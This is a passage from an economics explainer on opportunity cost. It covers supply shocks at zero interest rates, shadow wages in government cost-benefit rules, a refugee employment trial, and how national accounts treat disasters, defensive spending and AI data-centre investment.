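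The choice of shocks explains most of the disagreement. When Miyamoto and colleagues used the same kind of shocks as Wieland, they too found no significant difference between the two periods, but they point out that those shocks hardly move the oil price. Shocks that do move the price seem a better test, which is a reason to lean towards their result. But the difference they found in Japan is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only about a year after the shock, and they found no such difference in Canada or the euro area, where interest rates were also nearly constant for a time.

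A rise in oil prices is also a poor proxy for physical destruction, because it raises prices throughout the economy without destroying any Japanese factories. The earthquake flattened buildings, cut off electricity and interrupted supply chains. The fall in output in 2011 is still the direct evidence of the effect of physical destruction.

Wieland argues that changing the model to fit his evidence also removes its large multipliers for government spending. This does not settle the case of Jacques's drawer, because people in Wieland's model spend more when real interest rates fall, while in Keynes's chapter they spend more when their incomes rise. Someone can doubt that earthquakes stimulate spending through interest rates and still think that an unemployed glazier will buy more bread once he has a job.

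### Productivity gains in a slump

If a loss of capacity could raise output at zero interest rates, a gain in capacity could lower it, and a better machine could make a slump worse. Garin, Lester and Sims (2016) tested this in *Are Supply Shocks Contractionary at the ZLB?*, using American data on total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), adjusted for how intensively firms were using both. Productivity gains raised output more when interest rates were at zero than in normal times, the opposite of what the basic model implies. The gains lowered inflation more at zero rates, as in the model, but the expected drop in spending did not follow.

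So there is little support for holding back better machines until a slump is over. Miyamoto and colleagues' oil results are the main reason to keep the question open, because cheap oil, like better machines, lowers costs.

A productivity gain may still be worth less in a slump. Suppose a new tool halves the labour in a six-franc pane, freeing three francs' worth of the glazier's time. In a busy town he fits another customer's window, and society gains three francs' worth of glazing. In a town with no other customers he goes home early, and if he values his free time at a third of his pay, the gain is one franc. It rises to three when spending picks up. So Eggertsson's milder point, that adding capacity does little in the short run when spending is too low, still looks sound. Layoffs can also reduce sales at other firms, but that is a separate problem that does not depend on interest rates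 being stuck.

### Telling whether resources are idle

The first check is to compare the number of people looking for work with the number of open jobs. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). That is about 1.1 openings for every unemployed person, whereas in a slump there are several unemployed people for every opening.

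*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) shows that 4.6 percent of jobs were unfilled in October, compared with 7.5 percent at the peak in March 2022 and 4 percent at the low in December 2025. So employers were short of people, though much less so than in 2022.

Economists disagreed about the November report. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who thinks the country is at or near full employment and that "Few idle folks are available to put to work". Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak". The number of jobs fell by 6,000, and unemployment went down only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay had risen 3 percent over twelve months while prices rose 3.7 percent. This is evidence against Weinberg's view, because employers who are very short of workers usually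 raise wages faster.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who want work but have stopped looking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) lists 7.0 million unemployed in August, and another 5.7 million outside the labour force who wanted a job. Another 4.4 million were working part time because they could not get full-time hours. Not all of them could have started work the next day. Quiggin's threadbare glazier most resembles the 1.9 million people who had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more, about 1% of the American labour force.

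The interest rate also needs checking, because it shows whether the central bank still has room to act. Revell (2026, *The Fed is poised to raise rates again*) reports that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December 2026 by a quarter point, to between 4 and 4.25 percent, with inflation at 3.8 percent. Central banks raise rates to slow spending. The Fed can also cut by about four points if spending collapses, so the conditions for Eggertsson's paradox are absent. In Japan in early March 2011, by contrast, the overnight rate was below 0.1 percent and financial markets expected prices to be roughly flat for the next ten years, so the Bank of Japan had almost nothing left to cut.

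National figures can still mislead about a particular repair, because the workers were idle only if they would have had no other work that month. In November American employers cut 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality but added 8,000 in construction, and a laid-off hotel receptionist usually doesn't have the skills to reglaze a roof.

Suppose a storm breaks $100 million worth of windows, and nine out of ten of the glaziers who replace them would have been busy anyway. Counting the free time of the rest as worthless and leaving out any respending, since the Federal Reserve is raising rates to restrain it, the account is

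100 − 90 − 100 = −$90 million

If the storm hits a region where half the glaziers had no work, the loss is $50 million.

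## Putting a price on labour

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a project is worthwhile. Analysts add up the monetary value of what everyone gains from the project and subtract the value of what everyone gives up. They count wages as a cost, which seems odd when ministers promote the same project for the jobs it will create.

The reason is the same as in the case of Jacques, who gave up a pair of shoes to replace his window. A crane driver who spends a week working on a new bridge can't spend that week working on a hospital. Employers rarely pay people much more than their work brings in, and rival firms bid for anyone who is paid much less than that, so the driver's wage is a rough measure of the value of the work the hospital loses.

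### One worker's pay, person by person

Suppose a city hires 20 people for a year at $50,000 each to clear and replant its parks. Residents value the result at $600,000, which is $30,000 for each worker. Society's gain from hiring each worker depends on what that person would otherwise have done.

| Who gains or loses | The worker leaves another $50,000 job | The worker was idle |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
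| Residents who use the parks | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| The worker | $0 | +$50,000 |
| The old employer | $0 | – |
| Society | −$20,000 | +$30,000 |

When a government pays someone $50,000 to create parks worth $30,000, the overall gain or loss depends on what the worker was doing before. A worker who left another $50,000 job is no better off, and the old employer loses $50,000 of output but saves the same amount in pay. Taxpayers have therefore given up $50,000 for parks worth $30,000. If the worker was idle, no employer loses any output, and the pay is a real gain to the worker that cancels the $50,000 taxpayers paid.

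The mayor can announce 20 new jobs in both cases. Counting those jobs as a benefit means entering +$50,000 in the worker's row regardless of what the worker was doing before, which is correct only for people who were idle.

### The shadow wage

The shadow wage, or what society gives up when a person takes a job, puts both cases into one figure. For someone who would have had another job, it is the value of what they would have produced there, which is usually close to their pay. For someone who would have been out of work, it is the value of their free time. For a group of workers on the same pay it is an average:

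*shadow wage = share otherwise employed × pay + share otherwise idle × value of free time*

A parks programme destroys nothing, so the account used for the broken window loses its last term. Its opportunity cost splits into labour and materials, and a new cost appears because the city pays with taxes:

*net gain = value of the product − shadow wage bill − materials − cost of raising the taxes*

The tax money itself cancels out, like Jacques's six francs, but taxes also change what people do. A nurse who would have taken an extra shift for the full pay may turn it down for the after-tax pay, and the hospital loses a shift that was worth more than her evening off. Economists call this net loss the excess burden of a tax.

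Leave out materials, the excess burden and free time for the moment. If all 20 people would otherwise have worked at the same pay, the account is

600,000 − 1,000,000 = −$400,000

If half of them would have been idle, the shadow wage bill is only half as large:

600,000 − 500,000 = +$100,000

The programme breaks even when 40 percent would have been idle, because the other twelve workers would have produced $600,000 elsewhere.

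Those results understate the cost of the parks. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the method for federal agencies' cost-benefit analyses. Its *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) estimates the excess burden of American taxes at 25 cents per dollar raised, and asks agencies to add a second version of their analysis in which they multiply public spending by 1.25. Doing so here adds $250,000 to the cost of the parks. The table below also shows the results if idle people value their free time at a third of their pay.

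| Share who would have been idle | Simple account | With free time at a third of pay | With free time and tax costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$400,000 | −$400,000 | −$650,000 |
| Half | +$100,000 | −$67,000 | −$317,000 |
| All | +$600,000 | +$267,000 | +$17,000 |
| Share needed to break even | 40% | 60% | 97.5% |

The last column makes the programme look slightly worse than it is. The government no longer pays unemployment benefit to recipients it hires, so it needs to raise less in new taxes. If ten of the workers would each have received $15,000 in benefits, the excess burden falls from $250,000 to $212,500. Even so, a programme whose product is worth 60 percent of its wage bill is worthwhile only if nearly all its workers would otherwise be idle.

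### What governments tell their analysts

OMB tells agencies to treat resources as if they were "likely to be fully employed", and to leave employment and output multipliers out of the benefits. The second instruction follows from the first because, as OMB notes in its glossary, multiplier effects above 1.0 "require the existence of involuntary unemployment". The full-employment instruction begins with "generally", which leaves some room for exceptions in a slump.

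An analyst could easily use the wrong version of the circular. OMB replaced the 1992 text in November 2023, but its director, Russell Vought, revoked the replacement and reinstated the 1992 text on 8 April 2025 in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). OMB still maintains that text, and its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updates the interest rates in one appendix through December 2026.

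Many environmental statutes require the US Environmental Protection Agency to evaluate how its rules affect employment. In the third edition of its guidelines, EPA (2024) tells analysts to put those effects in a separate study of who gains and who loses, and in most situations to keep them out of the cost-benefit analysis. EPA reasons that at full employment a regulation may move workers between activities without changing how many people have jobs. The separate study must describe gains in employment as well as losses; for example, a rule that closes a coal unit may also create work for people who build filters.

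These guidelines cite the 2023 edition of another OMB circular, A-4, which OMB rescinded in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). The instruction about jobs does not depend on that edition.

EPA has long known about the gap. Its 2010 guidelines include an appendix on the problem, *Accounting for Unemployed Labor in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, but it is a single paragraph in which EPA promises a review that was still "under development". In 2024 the agency wrote that economists do not yet have a unified theory of how to include employment effects in these analyses.

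The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) is stricter about jobs. Officials must generally assume "full displacement", meaning that every worker on a new project has left a job elsewhere in the economy. A department can claim an exception only with compelling evidence and its chief economist's signature. This edition dates from 5 February 2026, and the government has withdrawn the earlier ones.

The British rule on multipliers resembles the American one but has a different justification. Almost any public spending sets off further rounds of spending, so the multiplier does not help officials choose between projects, even in a slump. In the town where Jacques kept his francs in a drawer, the respending was the same whether he bought a pane or a pair of shoes. This is a reason to ignore multipliers when choosing what to buy, but it does not settle whether a government should spend more in total.

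Cerruti and Pepin-Hall (2026) object that the UK government gives multipliers only three paragraphs, although people use them widely to appraise policies. They want a fuller description and a clearer warning about the risks of misuse.

The two governments also differ over taxes. British officials generally leave out the excess burden because ministers set departmental budgets before anyone compares projects. If all 20 park workers would otherwise have been idle, the account comes to +$267,000 by the British convention and +$17,000 by the American one. The British figure is suitable for choosing between parks and a library within a fixed budget, and the American one for deciding whether to raise the money.

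### When jobs count as a benefit

Analysts follow official rules in ordinary times, and economists mostly accept these rules for an economy at full employment. Economists disagree about how often exceptions arise and how large the benefit is when they do.

Haveman and Farrow (2011), in *Labor Expenditures and Benefit-Cost Accounting in Times of Unemployment*, argue that when unemployment is high, an analyst may show labour as both a cost and a benefit. Take the parks with half the workers idle. The analyst can enter the full $1,000,000 wage bill as a cost and add the idle workers' $500,000 of pay to the benefits:

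600,000 + 500,000 − 1,000,000 = +$100,000

The result is the same as with the shadow wage. Someone who used both methods, cutting the wage bill to $500,000 and adding the $500,000 to the benefits, would report a gain of $600,000. The ratio of benefits to costs is 1.2 with the shadow wage and 1.1 with the longer list, so ratios from analysts who used different methods are not comparable.

Haveman and Weimer (2015), in *Public Policy Induced Changes in Employment*, ask which labour market failures make a policy's effect on jobs count as a gain or loss. In an efficient economy, a policy that moves workers between jobs produces few gains or losses that are not already included in the wage bill. They examine two distortions that change this. When wages do not adjust, people who would work for less than the going rate stay unemployed. The second distortion is a shortage of ready money, which makes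 a spell without pay worse for people who have no savings.

The economist Timothy Bartik has argued that benefit-cost analyses should count the benefits of new jobs more often. In *Including Jobs in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012), he writes that these benefits can be substantial where unemployment is high, but finds that published estimates vary widely and that many recommended methods rest on arbitrary assumptions. His 2011 working paper of the same title proposes measuring the benefit from either workers' higher earnings or their reservation wages, with adjustments in both cases. A reservation wage is the lowest pay a person would accept, so someone who would have taken $30,000 and gets $50,000 is $20,000 better off.

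A worker's reservation wage can overstate what her labour costs society, because it includes the public benefits she would lose by taking a job. *The Cyclicality of the Opportunity Cost of Employment* (Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis, 2013) defines what a person gives up by taking a job as lost public benefits plus the value of time not working. A woman who receives $15,000 in benefits and values her free time at $10,000 will refuse any job that pays less than $25,000. But taxpayers save the $15,000 when she starts work, so her shadow wage is $10,000.

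The calculation also depends on what share of its workers a project draws from unemployment. Haveman and John Krutilla raised this question in 1968 and assumed a curve linking that share to the unemployment rate. In *An Empirical Estimate of the Labor Response Function for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Vitaliano (2012) replaced the assumption with an estimate based on unemployment and job vacancy data, and remarked that economists had largely neglected the subject since 1968. That kind of evidence suggests that an American project in late 2026, with 1.1 job openings for every unemployed person, would take most of its workers from other employers.

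A national average can hide large local differences. *How place-based policies can help American workers thrive* (Bartik, 2024) reports that 71 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs in Fresno County, California, compared with 85 percent in San Francisco County. Some of those without jobs in Fresno may not want one. Suppose 40 percent of the people a parks programme hired in Fresno would otherwise have been idle, and only 10 percent in San Francisco. For identical parks, the simple account would come to zero in Fresno and −$300,000 in San Francisco. This is a good argument for putting a project where more of the people hired would otherwise be idle, if a government is going to pay for it anyway. *Federal and state governments can help solve the employment problems of people* (Bartik, 2025) estimates that American governments already provide about $80 billion a year to help create jobs,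 and that they rarely target it.

For ordinary projects, Pannell Discussions' *BCA challenges* (2022) suggests that counting a small benefit from job creation is reasonable in many cases. The options it considers range from counting nothing to counting the whole salary.

The widest disagreement is over jobs that a policy destroys. In 2012 the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner proposed putting a price on the unemployment that environmental regulations cause. For a worker earning $50,000, they estimated a direct cost of $100,000 and up to $160,000 in costs to other people, for a total of up to $260,000. A rule that ended 100 jobs would carry an extra cost of up to $26 million, whereas an analyst following EPA's usual practice would add nothing.

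Zero is too low an estimate of what a layoff costs society, since people who lose a job may earn less for years afterwards. But the EPA says that adding up all their lost earnings can overstate the cost. If a refinery paid a man $50,000 for work worth $40,000, $10,000 of what he loses is money that his employer or its customers now keep.

Farber (2015), in *Accounting for Job Loss*, agrees that the harm of a layoff is a cost, but argues that analysts should count it for all layoffs, not only those caused by regulation. At $260,000 a job, a government would have reason to prevent mergers, cheaper imports and better machines as well as clean-air rules. Anyone who accepts the figure should use it in all those cases and weigh it against whatever the machines and imports save.

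### Paying people to work, or just paying them

The shadow wages so far have been positive or zero, because they treat an hour of work as an hour lost to something else. But some people would rather work than not, even without the pay. For them the shadow wage is negative, and a job can benefit society even if it produces nothing.

It is hard to find out how many such people there are. Unemployed people are unhappier than employed people, but unhappy people may find it harder to get work, and employed people also have more money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated these explanations with a randomised trial of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and could not legally hold formal jobs. The participants were aged 18 to 45, and none had worked in the previous two weeks.

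The researchers assigned 149 blocks of the camps at random to one of three groups and followed five people in each block for eight weeks:

| Group | Blocks | What people did | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 33 | Answered a short weekly survey | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | 33 | Answered the same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | 83 | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week | 450 taka on average |

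The job was to walk around the block four times a day and record on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours each working day. The pay of 450 taka a week probably doubled what a refugee could consume.

The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the 50-taka group, work raised the index by 0.21 units and cash raised it by 0.06, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The workers' depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). For comparison, refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence started with scores 0.26 standard deviations worse than the others. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which people can't improve just by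 wanting to please an interviewer.

After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers another week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. When the researchers then offered 200 taka for answering a brief survey instead, most of this group still chose the unpaid work. Hussam and colleagues estimate that 55 percent of all workers valued the week of work, apart from any pay, at more than 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings. In their abstract, they give the share willing to forgo cash as 66 percent. Of those who asked for the extra week, 99 percent completed it.

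The refugees' choices imply a shadow wage of −200 taka a week or lower for more than half of them. Keynes remarked that labour may be a benefit in itself to a man long out of work, and this was true of these refugees.

The researchers are less sure why the work helped. A printed certificate, meant to improve people's chances of another job, made no difference to their well-being, and neither did a calendar of working days. People who had been idle longest each day did not gain more than others. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men felt more valuable with work and less valuable with cash alone, while women felt more valuable with either. These differences between men and women are only suggestive, and the sample included only women whose husbands had allowed them to take part.

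### What the trial can show about make-work

The refugees' job was close to make-work, since the researchers designed it to test the effects of employment. But the workers didn't think of it that way. The researchers had told them that charities would use the information to plan services in the camps, so they had reason to believe that their tallies mattered.

The trial did not test whether work that people knew to be useless would have helped as much. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that people felt better because they were serving the community, which slightly favours make-work. They also cite research in which 94 percent of people in jobs that sociologists had called useless or alienating regarded their own work as meaningful. But the uselessness is much harder to ignore when a foreman has men move gravel across the yard and back.

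The trial tested about seven and a half hours a week of light, mostly clerical work for a kind employer, among people who had almost no other chance of a job and were idle for much of the day. The gain per hour would probably be smaller in a forty-hour week or in a town with other jobs. The cash may also have brought benefits that an index of mood does not capture. The researchers did not put a value on the tallies, which an evaluation of a public employment scheme would have to do.

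The benefit also depends on the worker having been unemployed. The UK government's *Green Book* recognises that unemployment lowers well-being by more than the loss of income explains. But officials must generally assume that every new worker has left another job, in which case a new project does not reduce unemployment and there is no such benefit.

The non-monetary value of work can go straight into the parks account. Suppose that the workers who would have been idle value having a job, over and above their pay and their lost free time, at a fifth of their pay. This is less than half of what most of the refugees gave up relative to their old wage. Each idle worker then has a shadow wage of −$10,000. With half the workers idle, the simple account rises to

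600,000 − 500,000 + 100,000 = +$200,000

and the programme breaks even when a third of them would have been idle instead of 40 percent. With OMB's tax costs, the share is 54 percent.

Now suppose the city has the same 20 people dig holes and fill them in, and all of them would otherwise have been idle. The work produces nothing of value, the workers gain $200,000 from having a job, and raising the taxes costs $250,000, so society loses $50,000. If the city would have given them the money as relief anyway, the taxes are the same either way and the loss disappears. Digging holes is then $200,000 better than relief, and replanting the parks is $800,000 better.

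## Reading GDP and the national balance sheet

A city adds as much to GDP by paying 20 people $1,000,000 to dig holes and fill them in as by paying them the same to replant its parks. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide. Other figures in the national accounts, which newspapers rarely quote, show more of what a country has gained or lost.

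### A warehouse in a hurricane

Suppose a major hurricane flattens a warehouse worth $10 million, and the owner rebuilds it a year later for the same price. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the U.S. national accounts, deducts nothing from GDP for the lost building, because GDP measures current production and the warehouse was built years ago. Sales that the tenants lose while they are closed do lower GDP, but BEA cannot separate that effect from everything else that happened in the quarter. BEA treats the insurer's payment as a capital transfer, not income, so it cancels out, much as Jacques's six francs did.

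The rebuilding does count, as investment. The loss appears only on the national balance sheet, where BEA updates the country's stock of buildings, equipment and software:

*new stock = old stock + investment − depreciation − other changes in volume*

Depreciation is the ordinary wearing out and ageing of fixed assets. Net domestic product is GDP minus depreciation. National accountants record disaster losses under "other changes in volume", so these losses reduce the stock of assets but not GDP or net domestic product.

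| Entries for the warehouse ($ million) | GDP | Net domestic product | Stock of buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hurricane destroys it | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| The owner rebuilds it | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Both together | +10 | +10 | 0 |

Someone who reads only the GDP column will make the bystanders' mistake. Even the +10 in that column is extra output only if the builders would otherwise have been idle.

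These rules apply only when property losses or insurance payouts exceed 0.1 percent of GDP, which was about $23 billion in 2021. Depreciation includes an allowance for normal accidental damage, so ordinary warehouse fires lower net domestic product a little every year, whereas a hurricane that destroys $25 billion of property doesn't lower it.

### When hurricanes lowered national income

BEA used to count disaster losses as depreciation. For the hurricanes of the third quarter of 2004, it made no adjustment to GDP but added $117.8 billion to depreciation, which lowered national income by the same amount. That figure is an annual rate, four times the quarter's amount, so the hurricanes destroyed about $29 billion of buildings and equipment. Most of the fall in income was in corporate profits, partly because insurers had to pay for other people's losses.

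A year later Hurricanes Katrina and Rita showed the drawback of this method. Nakamura and Sliker (2025), in *Climate Shocks in the Anthropocene Era*, report that depreciation jumped from an annual rate of $1.49 trillion to $1.90 trillion and then dropped to $1.56 trillion. GDP grew steadily, but national income fell at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the quarter of the hurricanes and rose at 18.9 percent in the next, mostly because that quarter had no comparable disaster.

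In 2009 BEA adopted a new international rule and moved catastrophic losses out of depreciation. Its revised figures for 2005 rise smoothly through the hurricanes. The headline figures no longer show the destruction, which appears instead in BEA's separate table of changes in the stock of assets.

### Charging for the disasters people expect

Leonard Nakamura, a retired Philadelphia Federal Reserve economist, and Brian Sliker, formerly of BEA, propose a compromise that would charge the expected yearly loss from disasters to depreciation and record only the difference between actual and expected losses on the balance sheet. If a country expects to lose $40 billion a year, and over three years loses nothing, then $90 billion, then $30 billion, depreciation would include $40 billion each year. The balance sheet would record a gain of $40 billion in the first year, a loss of $50 billion in the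 second and a gain of $10 billion in the third.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Charge to net domestic product before 2009 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Charge today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge under the proposal | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Left for the balance sheet under the proposal | −40 | 50 | −10 |

The expected loss has to be estimated from past disasters, and the American records are imperfect. One government series counts every weather disaster that cost at least $1 billion, but it includes crop failures and lost business as well as ruined buildings. BEA's series covers only the largest disasters. From 1980 to 2023, the first series totals $2,524 billion and BEA's totals $802 billion, both in 2023 prices. Nakamura and Sliker use the midpoint.

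On that basis, expected losses grew by 4.9 percent a year after inflation and rose from 0.12 to 0.40 percent of net domestic product. FRED's *Net domestic product*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives a 2023 total of $23.2 trillion, so a charge of 0.40 percent would have been about $93 billion that year.

The proposal would hardly affect growth, since net domestic product would have grown only 0.007 percentage points a year more slowly. But net investment, which is what the country adds to its capital stock after replacing what wears out, would have been 7 percent lower in 2023. The proposal therefore matters more to someone who wants to know whether the United States is building up wealth as fast as the accounts suggest than to someone who follows growth.

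Nakamura and Sliker don't try to separate the effects of climate change from those of the growing number of buildings in risky places. They admit that the pre-2009 method may be a better guide to well-being in a bad year. Disasters cost 1.0 percent of net domestic product in 2017, compared with 0.2 percent in 2016, and deducting the actual losses would probably have cut real growth in 2017 from 2.3 to 1.5 percent. The lower figure better shows how that year's storms and fires affected the country, but the deduction would make the following year's growth look too high.

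### Net product in the 2025 rules

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, gives net measures more weight. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts, in its recommendations for the edition, called growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred measure" of economic growth, to be used alongside GDP growth. A UN resolution on the new edition followed in June 2025 (UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025)). Changemakr, a climate news site, reports that governments aim to make the changes by 2029–2030, and that net product will also fall when a country uses up its oil, gas or coal.

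Statisticians have mostly quoted gross figures because depreciation is hard to estimate and to compare between countries. No transaction records a machine's ageing, so they have to assume how long machines last. A paper for the United Nations still argues for net measures. It cites a 2009 commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which saw net measures as a first step towards answering criticism of GDP as a measure of living standards.

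Switching from GDP to net domestic product would not show the damage from the American hurricane, because BEA excludes catastrophic losses from depreciation. The switch would matter more for assets that wear out quickly.

### Alarms, police and other defensive spending

Defensive spending, such as buying a burglar alarm or cleaning up an oil spill, prevents or repairs harm without adding any new benefit. GDP includes this spending, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* notes that accidents, pollution and natural disasters can increase GDP because people spend money on repairs.

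Kuznets, who produced the first official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 against using them to judge a nation's welfare. In 1972 the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to build a better measure of welfare. They took out spending they considered regrettable but necessary, such as police and national defence, and added the value of leisure and unpaid housework. Their measure grew, but more slowly than output. Later attempts include the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare and the Genuine Progress Indicator, both of which deduct some spending on preventing or repairing harm.

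Most statistical offices leave defensive spending in GDP. It is hard to say which spending is defensive, since a coat protects against cold and lunch against hunger. The accounts also treat the same protective work differently depending on who employs the worker. A shop guard's work is an input to the shop's sales, like a baker's flour, and GDP does not count it separately. If the shops dismiss their guards and the town hires the same people as police officers, GDP goes up, although the streets are no safer.

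Subtracting defensive spending can also rank places wrongly. Suppose two towns each produce $1,000,000 worth of goods and services. One spends $50,000 of it on alarms and has no burglaries. The other buys no alarms, and burglars do $80,000 of damage. Subtracting the alarms leaves the first town with $950,000 and the second with $1,000,000, so the safer town looks poorer. The subtraction works only if it also counts the burglary damage.

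The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter of the 2025 national accounting rules, puts measures such as unpaid housework and damage to ecosystems in separate accounts beside the main ones, instead of proposing a single indicator of well-being. Keeping them separate leaves GDP usable for forecasting jobs and tax revenue, where an alarm fitter's wages matter as much as anyone else's.

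Opportunity cost is a better way to judge a particular case than removing the alarm from GDP. If a family buys a $500 alarm instead of a $500 bicycle because of burglars, its loss is the bicycle.

### Data centres and imported chips

AI first shows up in the accounts as construction. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data centre in the United States, with $60 million of imported servers and $40 million of American building work and power equipment. Statisticians record $100 million of investment and subtract $60 million of imports:

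100 − 60 = +$40 million

Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes goods made abroad, so imported servers neither add to GDP nor reduce it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, and wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. Without the imports, the matching investment would have been missing as well.

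The opposite mistake is to quote investment's contribution to growth without subtracting imports. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment made up 50.2 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 before subtracting imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) does a similar calculation for 2025. The table's quarterly estimates by Federal Reserve staff come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

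| Percentage points of annualised GDP growth | Investment | Net imports | Left in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 (Carpinelli and colleagues) | above 1 | not given | almost 0.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (Soto and colleagues) | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 (Soto and colleagues) | about 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

AI spending's contribution to GDP growth swings a lot from quarter to quarter. Estimates of it are rough because the national accounts have no line for AI, so they all include ordinary office computers and software. For the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that computer and software investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled each other out. The comparison leaves out data-centre construction, which is domestic production.

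Those buildings also have an opportunity cost. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent in the same quarter because data centres squeezed it out. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in other structures had been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country could not find construction workers. Some of the $40 million in the example therefore displaced homes and offices that would otherwise have been built.

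### Servers that wear out quickly

Once the data centre opens, it adds to GDP through what it sells. A personal chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and the cost of training a new model counts as investment. If a carmaker rents the same computers to run its factory, the rent is an input to the cars and isn't counted separately.

Suppose the data centre sells $30 million of services a year to American consumers. If the $60 million of servers last five years and the $40 million of buildings and power equipment last forty, annual depreciation is $12 million on the servers and $1 million on the rest. The centre then adds $30 million a year to GDP but $17 million to net domestic product. If the servers last only three years, total depreciation is $21 million a year and the centre adds $9 million to net domestic product.

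| $ million, servers lasting five years | GDP | Net domestic product |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 40 | 40 |
| Five years of services | 150 | 85 |
| Total | 190 | 125 |

The $65 million gap consists of $5 million of wear on the buildings and the $60 million of foreign-made servers that are now scrap. GDP excludes the servers when they arrive and doesn't subtract their value as they wear out.

How much this matters depends on what the computers earn. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy look at a rack of 72 advanced chips that costs about $4.5 million to install, two-thirds of it for the servers. Cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, against running costs of about $0.2 million. With a three-year life, the servers lose about $1 million in value a year, a small part of even the lower rent. If competition cut that rent by three-quarters,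 depreciation would take up about 60 percent of what remained. The calculation assumes that the rack is always busy and that customers pay the published price, although large customers negotiate their own prices.

Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income over a long period, because owners have to keep replacing the equipment. Owners can slow the loss of value by moving older chips to easier work. Depreciation also depends on current replacement prices, and Baker reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026 after years of decline. Higher prices make the deduction for the same worn-out server larger than it would have been a year earlier.

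### When a paid service becomes nearly free

AI can also lower GDP while leaving people with just as much. Suppose 1,000 people each pay a translator $200 a year for their letters, then switch to a chatbot that translates them equally well for $20 a year. Their total spending on translation drops from $200,000 to $20,000 a year.

The effect on GDP depends on the other $180,000. If the customers spend it on restaurant meals and the translators find other work of equal value, GDP is unchanged, and society has the letters and the meals. If the customers save the money and the translators stay idle, GDP falls by $180,000. Customers are $180,000 better off and the translators $180,000 worse off, while society has the same letters and the translators have free time they may not want. (The fear of "ghost GDP", output that enters the accounts but never reaches workers as income, is about spending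 and not about this gap.)

Statisticians could correct for the price cut by treating the chatbot's letters as the same product at a tenth of the price. But statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, as Soto and colleagues point out, so a fall in price can look like a fall in output.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues developed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) to fill this gap. It adds consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. If each customer valued the letters at exactly $200, the surplus was zero with the translators and is $180 per person with the chatbot.

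| | Translators find other work | Translators stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP | $0 | −$180,000 |
| Change in consumer surplus | +$180,000 | +$180,000 |
| Change in GDP-B | +$180,000 | $0 |

GDP-B gives the right total in both cases, apart from the value of the translators' free time. It doesn't show that in the second case one group gained through another's loss.

### How much chatbots are worth to their users

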